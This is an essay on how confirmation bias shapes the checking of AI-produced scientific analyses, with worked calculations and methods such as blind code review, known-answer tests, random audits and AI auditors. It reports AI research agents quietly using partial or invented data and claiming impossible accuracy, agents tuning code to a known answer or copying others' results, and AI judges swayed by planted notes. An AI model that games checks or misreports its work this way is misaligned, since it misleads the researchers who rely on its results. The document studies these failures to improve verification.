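People sometimes follow an AI towards clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people facing everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one best option and three inferior ones. Some of the AI advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five-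 to eightfold. Most people still called these advisers helpful. But these were personal decisions in which people could reasonably disagree about what mattered, and the participants had no data or code to check.

Deferring to AI isn't always a mistake. In Anthropic's trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to 凤凰网. The typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who accepted all of the agent's advice would probably have produced sounder work than one who worked alone. But a person who has seen the agent be right many times has less reason to look closely when it is wrong.

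The coin flips also made the agent disagree with people far more often than an ordinary assistant might. If a researcher tells an agent what they expect, it may lean towards that answer, as Miao and colleagues' agents did, in which case the researcher has no surprising result to check.

### Accepting a result and looking for its errors

All of the experiments on agreement measured whether people adopted the AI's advice, how confident they felt, or how long they took, but none measured whether people searched an analysis for mistakes. A scientist who rejected a surprising result without finding what was wrong with it would be recorded as resisting the AI, and one who accepted it only after checking every line would be recorded as deferring to it.

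Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to measuring error detection. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check AI-suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. When correcting the AI took extra work, people corrected fewer of its mistakes. Paying them a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

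Those participants had no particular reason to expect one emissions figure over another, so Beck and colleagues couldn't test whether errors are harder to catch in results people expect. Their finding about extra work may still apply to scientists. When an AI's result looks right, finding a mistake means more work and losing a welcome answer, and a scientist can avoid both by not opening the code.

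Ferman and Finamor's coding test could be adapted to measure this directly. Researchers would give analysts a finished AI analysis with a planted error, randomly assigning whether the error produced an expected or a surprising result. They would record who opened the code, how long they spent on it and who found the error. If analysts deferred to the AI, most would miss the error in both groups. If they checked surprising results more carefully, those given a surprising result would open the code more often, but they might still miss the error if it was hard to see.

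## Which wrong AI results survive checking: a calculation

We can't say how many wrong results, expected or unexpected, get published until somebody measures how well people check AI analyses. But simple arithmetic can show what the answer depends on. All the inputs here are illustrative, including the few that come from experiments.

### A thousand analyses

Suppose AI analysts answer 1,000 different questions. Each question has two possible answers, and the researcher expects one of them.

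| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the expectation is true | 0.8 |
| *e* | Share of analyses that are flawed | 0.2 |
| *q* | Share of flawed analyses that give the expected answer | 0.5 |
| *dE* | Detection rate when the result is expected | 0.1 |
| *dU* | Detection rate when the result is unexpected | 0.9 |

We assume that an analysis without a flaw always gives the true answer, and that a flaw is equally likely to produce the expected answer whether the expectation is true or false. We also assume that researchers correct every flaw they find and publish all 1,000 results.

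Of the 200 flawed analyses, 100 give the expected answer. The expectation is true in 80 of these cases, so 80 analyses are right by luck and 20 are wrong. The other 100 give the unexpected answer, and of these 80 are wrong and 20 are right by luck. Before anybody checks, surprising wrong results outnumber expected wrong results by four to one because the expectation is usually true.

The researchers then find 10% of the flaws behind expected results and 90% of the flaws behind unexpected ones. That leaves 18 wrong results that match expectations and 8 that don't. In general, the share of all analyses that end up in each group is:

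- Expected but wrong: *e* × *q* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *dE*)
- Unexpected but wrong: *e* × (1 − *q*) × *p* × (1 − *dU*)

Since *e* appears in both lines, the number of flaws doesn't affect which group is larger. Expected-but-wrong results are more numerous when

*q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *dE*) > (1 − *q*)*p*(1 − *dU*)

With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.8, researchers would have to miss flaws behind expected results more than four times as often as flaws behind surprising ones. In this example, they miss 90% of the flaws behind expected results and 10% of those behind surprising ones, a ratio of nine to one.

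### Three meanings of "most likely to be published"

Corrections also move results from one group to the other. Here they turn 72 wrong surprises into expected results and 2 wrong expected results into surprises, so the researchers publish 810 expected results and 190 unexpected ones. Whether expected-but-wrong results are the "most likely to be published" then depends on what one counts:

| Question | Expected results | Unexpected results |
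|---|---|---|
| Survival: what share of the wrong results got through checking? | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Number: how many wrong results were published? | 18 | 8 |
| Error rate: what share of the published results are wrong? | 18 of 810 (2.2%) | 8 of 190 (4.2%) |

A laboratory can judge its checking by the survival rate, the share of wrong results that pass. Someone planning to clean up the literature needs the number of wrong results that pass. A reader with one paper needs the error rate, the share of passing results that are wrong. In this example, that reader should trust a surprising result a little less than an expected one, even though researchers caught far more of the flaws behind surprises. True surprises are rare, so the few false ones that pass make up a larger share of the surprising results that survive checking.

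### When errors lean towards the expected answer

Sycophancy and findings recalled from training data would both raise *q*, the share of flaws that give the expected answer, though the experiments that gave agents opposite beliefs don't provide a figure for it. If *q* is 0.8, about 29 expected and 3 unexpected results are wrong after checking. The error rates are then 3.5% for expected results and 1.8% for unexpected ones, reversing the earlier order, so the unexpected results are more trustworthy. The two rates are equal when *q* is about two-thirds.

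If researchers checked all results equally, wrong expected results would outnumber wrong surprises only if *q* were larger than *p*. An AI would have to give the expected answer more often than that answer is true.

The 10% and 90% detection rates are deliberately far apart. In the World Bank coding test, Ferman and Finamor estimated that 7.8% of candidates caught the error when its result was expected and about 9.2% when it wasn't. The table shows what happens with those rates instead, keeping *p* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.2:

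| Illustrative inputs | Wrong and expected | Wrong and unexpected | Error rate, expected | Error rate, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5, detection 10% and 90% | 18 | 8 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| *q* = 0.8, detection 10% and 90% | 29 | 3 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| *q* = 0.5, detection 7.8% and 9.2% | 18 | 73 | 2.5% | 28.6% |
| *q* = 0.8, detection 7.8% and 9.2% | 29.5 | 29.1 | 3.7% | 14.6% |

At the coding test's rates, checking barely changes the ratio of wrong surprises to wrong expected results. With *q* at 0.5, the ratio stays at about four to one, and more than a quarter of the published surprises would be wrong. A laboratory with these rates would gain much more from finding more errors of any kind than from closing the gap of 1.4 percentage points.

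### The case for checking surprises harder

Unequal checking can also be the best use of limited time. In the original example, 38% of the unexpected results are flawed before checking, compared with 14% of the expected ones. Suppose a check always finds any flaw. The researchers would then reach their detection rates by checking 234 of the 260 unexpected results and 74 of the 740 expected ones, or 308 in all. If they spread the same 308 checks evenly across all 1,000 results, about 69 wrong results would remain instead of 26.

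They would do even better to check every surprising result before any expected one, which would leave about 19 wrong answers. Even with *q* at 0.8, checking a surprising result removes a wrong answer four times as often as checking an expected one.

This defence assumes that checks are scarce. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which benchmarks AI reviewers on planted errors, mentions a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors. If such a system found 71.6% of all flaws, whether the results were expected or not, about 28 wrong results would remain, almost as few as with the unequal human checks. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones AI analysts make, and the benchmark didn't count false alarms, which would take up researchers' time.

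#### The Bayesian argument

The 38% is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

chance that an unexpected result is flawed = *e*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)] = 0.10 ÷ 0.26 = 38%

People often reason this way. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who says she saw a coyote near her house. Coyotes live in the hills there, so the writer believes her. If she reported a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating, even though her eyesight is the same in both cases.

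Koehler, who sent fictional telepathy studies to parapsychologists and sceptics, made a similar argument about scientists. If someone has good reason to believe a hypothesis, a study that contradicts it is more likely to have been done badly, so rating its quality lower may be justified. Koehler also gave reasons for not running science on this principle, an obvious one being that each of his groups could use it to mark down the other's evidence.

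The argument supports suspicion, but it doesn't settle how a suspicious researcher should respond. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends looking for the flaw but not dismissing the result. He starts from a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and ended up disagreeing more. They had read the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and many of the faults they found were real. Critics have since questioned the experiment's methods, as Henderson and Gebharter note in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, but Kelly's argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

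Kelly imagines Socrates offering Cebes an argument that the soul is immortal. Cebes could reply that the conclusion is false, so the argument must be flawed somewhere. Or his disbelief could make him read the argument closely enough to find a real equivocation. In the second case, his disbelief only prompted the search, and the flaw would be just as real if an admirer of Socrates had found it. The same is true of the researcher who found the unit error behind the 40-point rise in blood pressure.

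Kelly adds that science as a whole gives anomalies this kind of extra attention, and he doesn't think scientists are unreasonable to do so.

#### Replies to the defence

The psychologists who ran the death-penalty experiment thought it reasonable to give more credence to studies that match a well-supported belief. Kelly objects that this can make a person's final opinion depend on the order in which they see the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a person who discounts whatever conflicts with their existing belief will side with whichever one they happened to consult first.

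Bayes' theorem doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same final probability in either order. But people using it have to revise their opinion of the earlier evidence too. A scientist who accepts an expected AI result on Monday and gets a contradictory one on Friday should become more suspicious of both, though in practice they may check only the code behind Friday's result.

Extra scrutiny can also make opinions depend on timing, since it leads people to look for different flaws and think of different explanations. Kelly accepts this and argues that two people who have done so no longer have the same evidence, even if they have read the same studies, so each may reasonably reach a different conclusion. MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* reports that the philosopher Kevin Dorst also thinks people can reasonably grow further apart because they look for flaws in different places.

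*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, a 2021 reply to Kelly, argues that he goes too far. It accepts extra scrutiny only from someone capable of giving the contrary evidence a generous hearing. Otherwise, it says, scrutiny is irrational for the same reasons dogmatism is. An AI user who keeps asking for another version until the surprising result disappears would fail this test, even if each request sounded reasonable.

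Kelly concedes that people who know they check unwelcome evidence harder should become less confident in the beliefs that this habit has probably favoured. Suppose, similarly, that a friend tells you only the bad things about a man called Leopold. You may reasonably think badly of him until you learn what your friend has been leaving out.

Dorst goes further and argues that it can be rational to predict which way your beliefs will change. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard Bayesian rule that you should already have made any change in belief you can predict. In the original example, checking predictably raises the share of results that confirm expectations from 74% to 81%. Someone who knew all the inputs would conclude from either figure that the expectation was true 80% of the time, so the rise should not make them more confident.

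Kelly's advice is hard to follow because researchers don't know the inputs. With the 10% and 90% detection rates, a published surprise deserves more doubt than an expected result if *q* is 0.5, but less if *q* is 0.8.

### The cost when the expectation is false

The overall figures don't show that unequal checking works best on questions where the researcher was already right. If the expectation is true, only 1% of published results wrongly contradict it. If it is false, 9% wrongly confirm it, because half of the flawed analyses give the expected answer and 90% of those survive checking. If the share of flawed analyses that give the expected answer, *q*, is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the 9% rises to about 14%.

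Running more studies of a false expectation doesn't reduce the 9%. Most studies would still give the right answer, but scientists often average effect sizes, and that average can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 trials test a blood-pressure drug that does nothing. Flaws make 100 of them show a fall of 8 points and another 100 show a rise of 8 points, while the rest correctly show no change. Before checking, the errors cancel out. If researchers expect a fall, 90 of the false falls survive checking but only 10 of the false rises do, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure by 0.64 points on average. Ten thousand trials would give the same average with a smaller margin of error, which would make the mistake look more certain.

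Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, simulated a similar problem for a whole field. They split the error in the field's average estimate into three parts: ordinary noise, a bias that all the studies share, and a floor created by errors that tend to occur together. More studies reduce only the noise. In their simulation, AI increases the number of studies but also the shared errors, so the benefit eventually runs out. They built the increase in shared errors into the simulation, so it shows only that this could happen.

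The defence of unequal checking also depends on how often expectations are true, which researchers may overestimate. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that about 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear to succeed, but only about 36% of the findings in a sample of 100 studies replicated. The 36% is only a rough guide to how often psychologists' expectations are true, because a failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false.

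But if *p* really is 0.36 and the other original inputs stay the same, about 58 expected results and 4 surprises would be wrong after checking. That is 14% of published expected results and less than 1% of published surprises. The researchers would make about 590 checks, because surprises would be so common. Spreading those checks evenly would leave 41 wrong results instead of 61.

With *q* at 0.5, checking a surprising result removes more errors than checking an expected one only if the expectation is true more than half the time. With *q* at 0.8, the expectation has to be true more than about 65% of the time. A researcher who is overconfident about a hypothesis will therefore also be overconfident that surprises are the best place to look for mistakes.

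### What journals leave out

The calculation so far assumes that everything gets published. If journals instead favor surprises, publishing all of them but only half of the expected results, 9 wrong expected results and 8 wrong surprises are published, so the difference in number almost disappears. The error rates remain 2.2% for expected results and 4.2% for surprises, because journals that select only by whether a result is expected reject the same proportion of right and wrong expected results.

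A researcher who expects a drug to work will be surprised if it does nothing, but editors may have little interest in that result, and the researcher may never write it up. Chauhan cites Franco and colleagues' study of survey experiments, which found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones and 60 points more likely to be written up.

Suppose 60% of results that find an effect are published, but only 20% of results that don't. If the expected effect isn't real, 90 of 1,000 analyses wrongly find it and 910 correctly don't. Readers would see 54 of the wrong results and 182 of the right ones, so 23% of published results would wrongly confirm the effect, compared with 9% of all the analyses.

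The missing null results could also affect later AI analyses. If the literature makes effects look more common than they are, models trained on it may lean towards finding them, which would raise *q*. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) hypothesizes that AI reviewers trained on a literature with more than 85% positive results may not recognize failure. If so, they might miss more of the flaws behind expected effects.

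Chauhan estimates that retrieving papers, writing from them and judging the output could together amplify the literature's bias by a factor of about 2.2. This figure is the product of three assumed factors, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which nobody has measured in a working AI system.

Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. In both medicine and social science, the share of papers whose abstracts reported no null findings had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, but other things changed in those years, and an abstract may omit a null result that the paper reports.

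### Many AI runs with the same error

A researcher might guard against a flawed analysis by running the AI several times. Suppose the expectation is false and each run has a 9% chance of wrongly confirming it after checking. If the runs fail independently, the chance that three runs all wrongly confirm it is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 1 in 1,400. If they all share one flaw and the researcher makes one decision about whether to check, the chance is still 9%, or about 1 in 11, so three matching answers are no stronger evidence than one, though the researcher would probably find them far more convincing.

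Shared flaws can also help wrong, surprising results survive checking. A scientist who gets the same strange answer three times may decide it is real and stop looking for a mistake. That would lower *dU*, the detection rate that unequal checking normally keeps high.

How independent different AI models are is partly measurable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If all the errors are equally large on average and equally correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *n* correlated ones are worth:

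independent answers = *n* ÷ [1 + correlation × (*n* − 1)]

At a correlation of 0.77, three answers are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 1.3. Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1. The 0.77 comes from older models making forecasts, so the figures for today's AI data analysts could be quite different. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that nine AI judges on a panel shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

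Repeated runs on one dataset are also limited because they all use the same evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had AI agents extract information from artificial documents and combined their reports as if they were independent. With one report, the estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same source, the range was much too narrow, containing the true value only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the number of separate sources rose to 16 and the number of reports stayed fixed.

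AI runs often disagree, so they don't all share every error. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and asked each to test six hypotheses. The agents' estimates varied widely, but the differences often came from a few choices, and the agents tried a narrower set of methods than human teams had. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but at most 0.25 points among agents that measured volume the same way, either in dollars or in shares.

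Those choices were defensible, but a mistaken choice could produce equally close agreement. The agents' estimates also converged for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Written reviews by other AIs hardly changed the spread of the estimates, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated, some of them found other agents' results and copied them.

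## Ways to check AI analyses whatever the result

Three AI runs that agree may all contain the same mistake, and a researcher who likes their answer has little reason to look for it. One remedy is to decide what to check before anyone knows whether the result looks right, as physicists do in blind analysis. Several procedures apply this idea to AI analyses, and each catches different mistakes.

### Reading the code before the result

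In a result-hidden review, an AI agent writes the analysis code, and a program runs it but withholds the estimates. A reviewer reads the code and can see which variables the agent used, whom it excluded and how many rows remained after each step. The reviewer must approve or correct the analysis before seeing the result. This can catch any mistake that is visible in the code, including one that gives the expected answer.

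*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a framework in which agents run their analysis on simulated data, then on 10% of the real data, and then stop. A person receives a summary of the draft, the AI reviewers' verdict and the 10% results, and decides whether the agents can analyze the rest. The 10% sample can reveal faults that simulations don't contain, but it also partly reveals the answer, so a strange partial result may still get more attention than an ordinary one.

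Hiding the result from the person isn't enough if the agent can see it. The agents that Miao and colleagues studied reacted to their own estimates for ten rounds, so a reviewer who read only the final code would have seen choices shaped by the results. A laboratory could have the agent write its code using simulated data, then run that code on the real data where the agent can't see the output.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, also separated writing code from running it, but for a different reason. In their four attempts to have AI agents produce machine-learning papers with little help, the agents tended to swap a difficult method for a simpler one when they ran into errors. Trehan and Chopra therefore had the agents write the code, then verify and test it, and only then run it. Three of the four attempts still failed, so the project can't show how much this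 helped.

The main evidence for reading the code before the result comes from people who saw an answer first. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people received a language model's answer to a question and then researched the question online themselves. They became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong and they could earn money for being accurate. A scientist who sees a welcome estimate before opening the script is in a similar position, although the people in the study weren't reviewing code.

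The main drawback of hiding the result is the time it takes the reviewer. It also makes reviewers check different results more equally without making them better at finding errors. Nine in ten candidates in the World Bank coding test missed the error whichever result they saw, and most of them would presumably have missed it if they had seen no result.

### Testing the analysis on data with a known answer

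A known-answer test runs the analysis code on data whose correct result the researcher already knows. The data may be simulated, or real with the group labels shuffled or an effect added. The test doesn't depend on what anyone expects of the real result, but it has to be able to detect the kind of mistake that was made.

Suppose 40,000 pupils take part in a trial of a teaching programme that does nothing, with 20,000 in each group. Real scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the file records missing scores as 99, as in the World Bank coding test. There are 100 missing scores in the programme group and 70 in the other. If the AI analyst leaves the 99s in, the programme appears to raise scores by

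(100 − 70) × 99 ÷ 20,000 = 0.15

The standard error is about 0.065, so the effect is statistically significant, and its size is about what we would expect from earlier trials. The table shows the results that several tests would produce.

| Test | Correct code gives | Code that keeps the 99s gives | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores with nothing missing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Simulated scores with the 99s left in place | 0 | 0.15 | Yes |
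| Shuffled group labels, average estimate | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shuffled group labels, spread of estimates | 0.010 | 0.065 | Only if someone knows the right spread |
| Adding 0.5 to the programme group's real scores, change in estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Simulated data catch the mistake only if they have the same oddities as the real file. Shuffling the labels spreads the 99s evenly between the groups on average, which hides the problem. Someone who used the shuffles only to test significance would be reassured, because few shuffles would produce a difference as large as 0.15. The added effect shows that the code can find a real difference, but not that it avoids reporting a false one.

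Shuffling is better at catching code that leaks the answer into the analysis, such as Poldrack's program, which was tested on its own training data. When the labels are shuffled, a program should do no better than chance, so a high score reveals a leak.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI research systems against a known limit on accuracy instead of a known answer. The systems were given a classification task in which 20% or 30% of the test labels had been secretly flipped, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In 20 runs, one system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% three times and 97.5% once. Its logs and code showed that it had often used only a small part of the data or made up its own, and the papers it wrote sometimes didn't mention this.

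Without the flipped labels, a score of 100% might have looked like a success. But comparing scores with the 70% limit couldn't reveal every substitution. In one run, the other system, Agent Laboratory, also invented a dataset but scored 66%. Luo and colleagues found that substitution by reading the code.

Once somebody has built these tests, a computer can rerun the analysis many times with little effort, so the main work is thinking of what could go wrong. An agent that has access to the right answer may adjust its code to produce it, as Claude did for Schwartz, so it is safer to mix the test data with the real data without telling the agent which is which.

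### Auditing results that look right

A laboratory that checks the code only when a result looks odd learns how often odd results are flawed, but almost nothing about how often expected ones are. To find out, it can randomly audit some of the expected results, checking them as thoroughly as the odd ones.

Suppose a laboratory has 740 results that matched its expectations, audits 50 at random and finds flaws in 7. Its best estimate is that 14% of the 740 are flawed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%. If the 50 audits find no flaws, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. At two hours per audit, checking 50 results would take 100 hours, and checking all 740 would take almost 1,500.

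Audits can also measure how many flaws the ordinary checks catch. The auditors would examine a random sample before those checks, keep their findings secret, and then count how many of the same flaws the checks caught. Comparing this rate with the rate for surprising results would show how unequal the checking is. The laboratory would still correct every flaw found before publication.

Auditors also miss mistakes, so the 14% is probably too low. Planting some errors gives a rough correction. If the auditors find 60% of the planted errors, and real errors are equally easy to find, 7 flaws in 50 suggests a true rate of about 23%.

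*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes automated checks for all AI research, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of the most important claims. The random samples are essential because Mo would also require human review when an agent's output departs from the expected pattern. That rule alone would subject unexpected results to more scrutiny than expected ones. Researchers should also separate the random samples from the flagged items when they estimate the error rate, since flagged items are not representative of all results.

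### Comparing a claim with thousands of other analyses

An audit can approve every line of an analysis without revealing that the agent tried 99 others. Miao and colleagues designed the Agentic Bootstrap for this problem. It estimates how unusual a claim is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have run on the same data. For the immigration question, it worked like this:

1. A language model wrote descriptions of researchers who favoured immigration, opposed it or had no stated view.
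2. Twenty agents took each role and fitted 100 specifications apiece, recording all of them, which gave about 6,000.
3. The researchers discarded unusable estimates, and another AI removed specifications that it judged seriously mistaken. That left 4,392.
4. The researchers compared a human team's result with the results of those specifications.

The m-value is the outcome of the last step:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the claim, share at or above it)

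One human analysis reported a strongly negative effect, with a Z-statistic of −12.2. Only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result that low or lower. Doubling that share, to allow for equally unusual results at the high end, gives an m-value of 0.03. A p-value, by contrast, takes the choice of analysis as given.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams. If the specifications had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' own significant results.

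Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible but not the only explanation. About 20% of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and that alone may make their results look extreme. The 897 specifications are also less informative than 897 independent ones would be, because each team contributed many.

The reference collection cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question. When the researchers rebuilt it with GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results.

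The m-value treats expected and unexpected claims alike, but it can't detect an error that all the runs share. If every agent left the 99s in the teaching data, their estimates would cluster around 0.15, and a published estimate of 0.15 would look typical. A careful analyst who removed the 99s and found no effect might get a small m-value and come under suspicion. The method is therefore much better at catching a result picked from the edge of the range than an error that leaves the result near the middle, where wrong results that match expectations are likely to be.

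### Keeping a record of the work

A finished paper rarely shows how many analyses came before it. Luo and colleagues tested how much a record of those analyses helps an AI auditor find four faults in AI-written research: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused measures of success, and reporting only the best of several attempts. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

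| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. The logs and code helped a great deal, especially with leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%. But the false-alarm rate was 30%, so if one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. The researchers also inserted some of the faults themselves. They used a 2025 model, so a current auditor might do better.

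In another experiment, they gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that project 49% of the time, but never when the scores weren't swapped. Without the record of discarded attempts, a reader would see only the winning project and its excellent score.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (December 2026), Trattner points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. The timing matters because the analysts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices afterwards.

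In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) objects that journals can't enforce disclosure rules, that honest authors attract suspicion while dishonest ones disclose nothing, and that a disclosure doesn't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions. That last objection is much weaker against a log that contains the code and the rejected analyses. The enforcement problem applies to any record that authors write themselves, which is a good reason to have software create the record automatically, as Mo recommends. Mo admits that automatic logging takes storage and money and can expose sensitive data.

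A useful record would also state what the researcher expected, written down before the result appeared, and list each later correction with the estimate before and after it. Anyone could then count how many corrections moved the estimate towards the expectation. A large imbalance would show where to audit, but it wouldn't prove that the researcher checked surprising results more closely than expected ones, since surprising results are flawed more often when expectations are good.

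### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. It offers little protection when a language model produces the data, for example by sorting thousands of diary entries into categories, because a researcher can secretly try many prompts before publishing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose running the study on a model that hasn't been released when the plan is published, so that researchers can't tune their prompts to it. Researchers settle the prompts, settings and statistical test on current models, publish them with rules for which future models qualify, and then use the first qualifying model released afterwards.

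They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which should be about half the time. A combination of model and settings counted as a false finding if it missed the right answer by at least three percentage points in the direction a dishonest researcher would want. The next model failed to repeat 17 of 23 false findings on the first question (74%) and 32 of 44 on the second (73%).

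The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 44 of the 184 usable combinations in the published results crossed the threshold. A combination picked at random would have stayed below it 76% of the time. Most of the false findings on that question may have been luck, which any fresh test would have exposed. But a prompt that biases every model in the same way could still produce a false finding after the change.

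The wait for a new model was modest, averaging 14.5 days. When the researchers added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run of the old one. But the procedure only stops people from choosing a convenient setup. If the preregistered code mishandles missing values, it will do so with the next model too.

### Using a second model as the checker

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested simple rule-based programs and an AI auditor from a different company than the model it checked. In one experiment, 49 reports contained numbers that didn't match their own results files or logs, and another 25 contained a wrong number that also appeared in their results files and logs. The rule-based program caught all 49 mismatches but none of the other 25 errors. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer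 from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

The two kinds of checker also complemented each other on data tables with planted faults, such as a missing-value code of −999. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The auditor missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled outcome column. A program can easily count duplicates, so there is little reason to use a language model for that.

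Scientific code was harder. After a single reading, the auditor flagged 62% of the defective programs and 20% of the correct ones. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the code caught far fewer defects, which may reflect shared blind spots. But it also raised fewer false alarms and ran with different settings, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. On everyday programming tasks, 40 readings by six models still missed 32 of 110 defects. Two AI raters thought that in 25 of those 32 cases the instructions didn't settle the right answer, a problem that extra readers can't fix.

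#### Whether cheap AI labour makes checking equal

At these prices, a laboratory can afford to have an AI auditor read every analysis, whatever its result. If 200 of 1,000 analyses were flawed and the auditor performed as it did on scientific code, it would flag about 123 of the flawed analyses and 158 of the sound ones. Someone would then have to check about 280 flagged analyses, more than half of which would be sound.

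Asymmetric scrutiny can return at this stage. A scientist who knows that many alarms are false may dismiss an alarm about a welcome result but pursue one about an unwelcome result. Errors would then be corrected unevenly, even though every analysis was checked the same way. Scientists can avoid this by dealing with the alarms before seeing the results. Dealing with 280 alarms takes much less time than reading 1,000 analyses.

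#### Checkers that know the expected answer

Experiments show that AI checkers can have confirmation bias, although Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, lists freedom from it among the advantages of AI in science. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges tools to inspect another agent's work, then added a false note saying that an expert had already determined whether the work met its requirements. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it.

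A judge could do the checks and still be misled. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but marked the work as failed anyway, in deference to the expert. The two Claude judges made this kind of mistake in 67% to 75% of the cases where the note misled them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, in which AI judges score less independently when they see earlier scores.

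On four of the five sets of tasks, a note saying that work had failed did more damage than one saying it had succeeded. A scientist telling a checker that a result looks right is more like the note reporting success, so the 40% may overstate the danger of doing this. Some danger remains, since Codex caught fewer non-reproducible findings in the SocSci-Repro-Bench test when the prompt favoured confirmation.

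Warning the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts helps. For one judge, a one-line warning reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

A simpler method is not to tell the checker what result anyone expects. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) recommends removing authors' names and affiliations, including those in file paths and the code's edit history, before an AI reviews a paper. It also recommends rerunning some reviews with invented details to see whether the verdict changes. A laboratory could do the same with results by showing the checker one analysis twice, reversing the sign of the estimate the second time.

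A model may still recall the published answer to a well-known question. Neutral names such as "group A" and "outcome 1" would make that harder but also remove information the checker needs. For example, Dong's auditor used the meaning of a column, the average radius of three atoms, to find a unit error that had made the number impossibly small.
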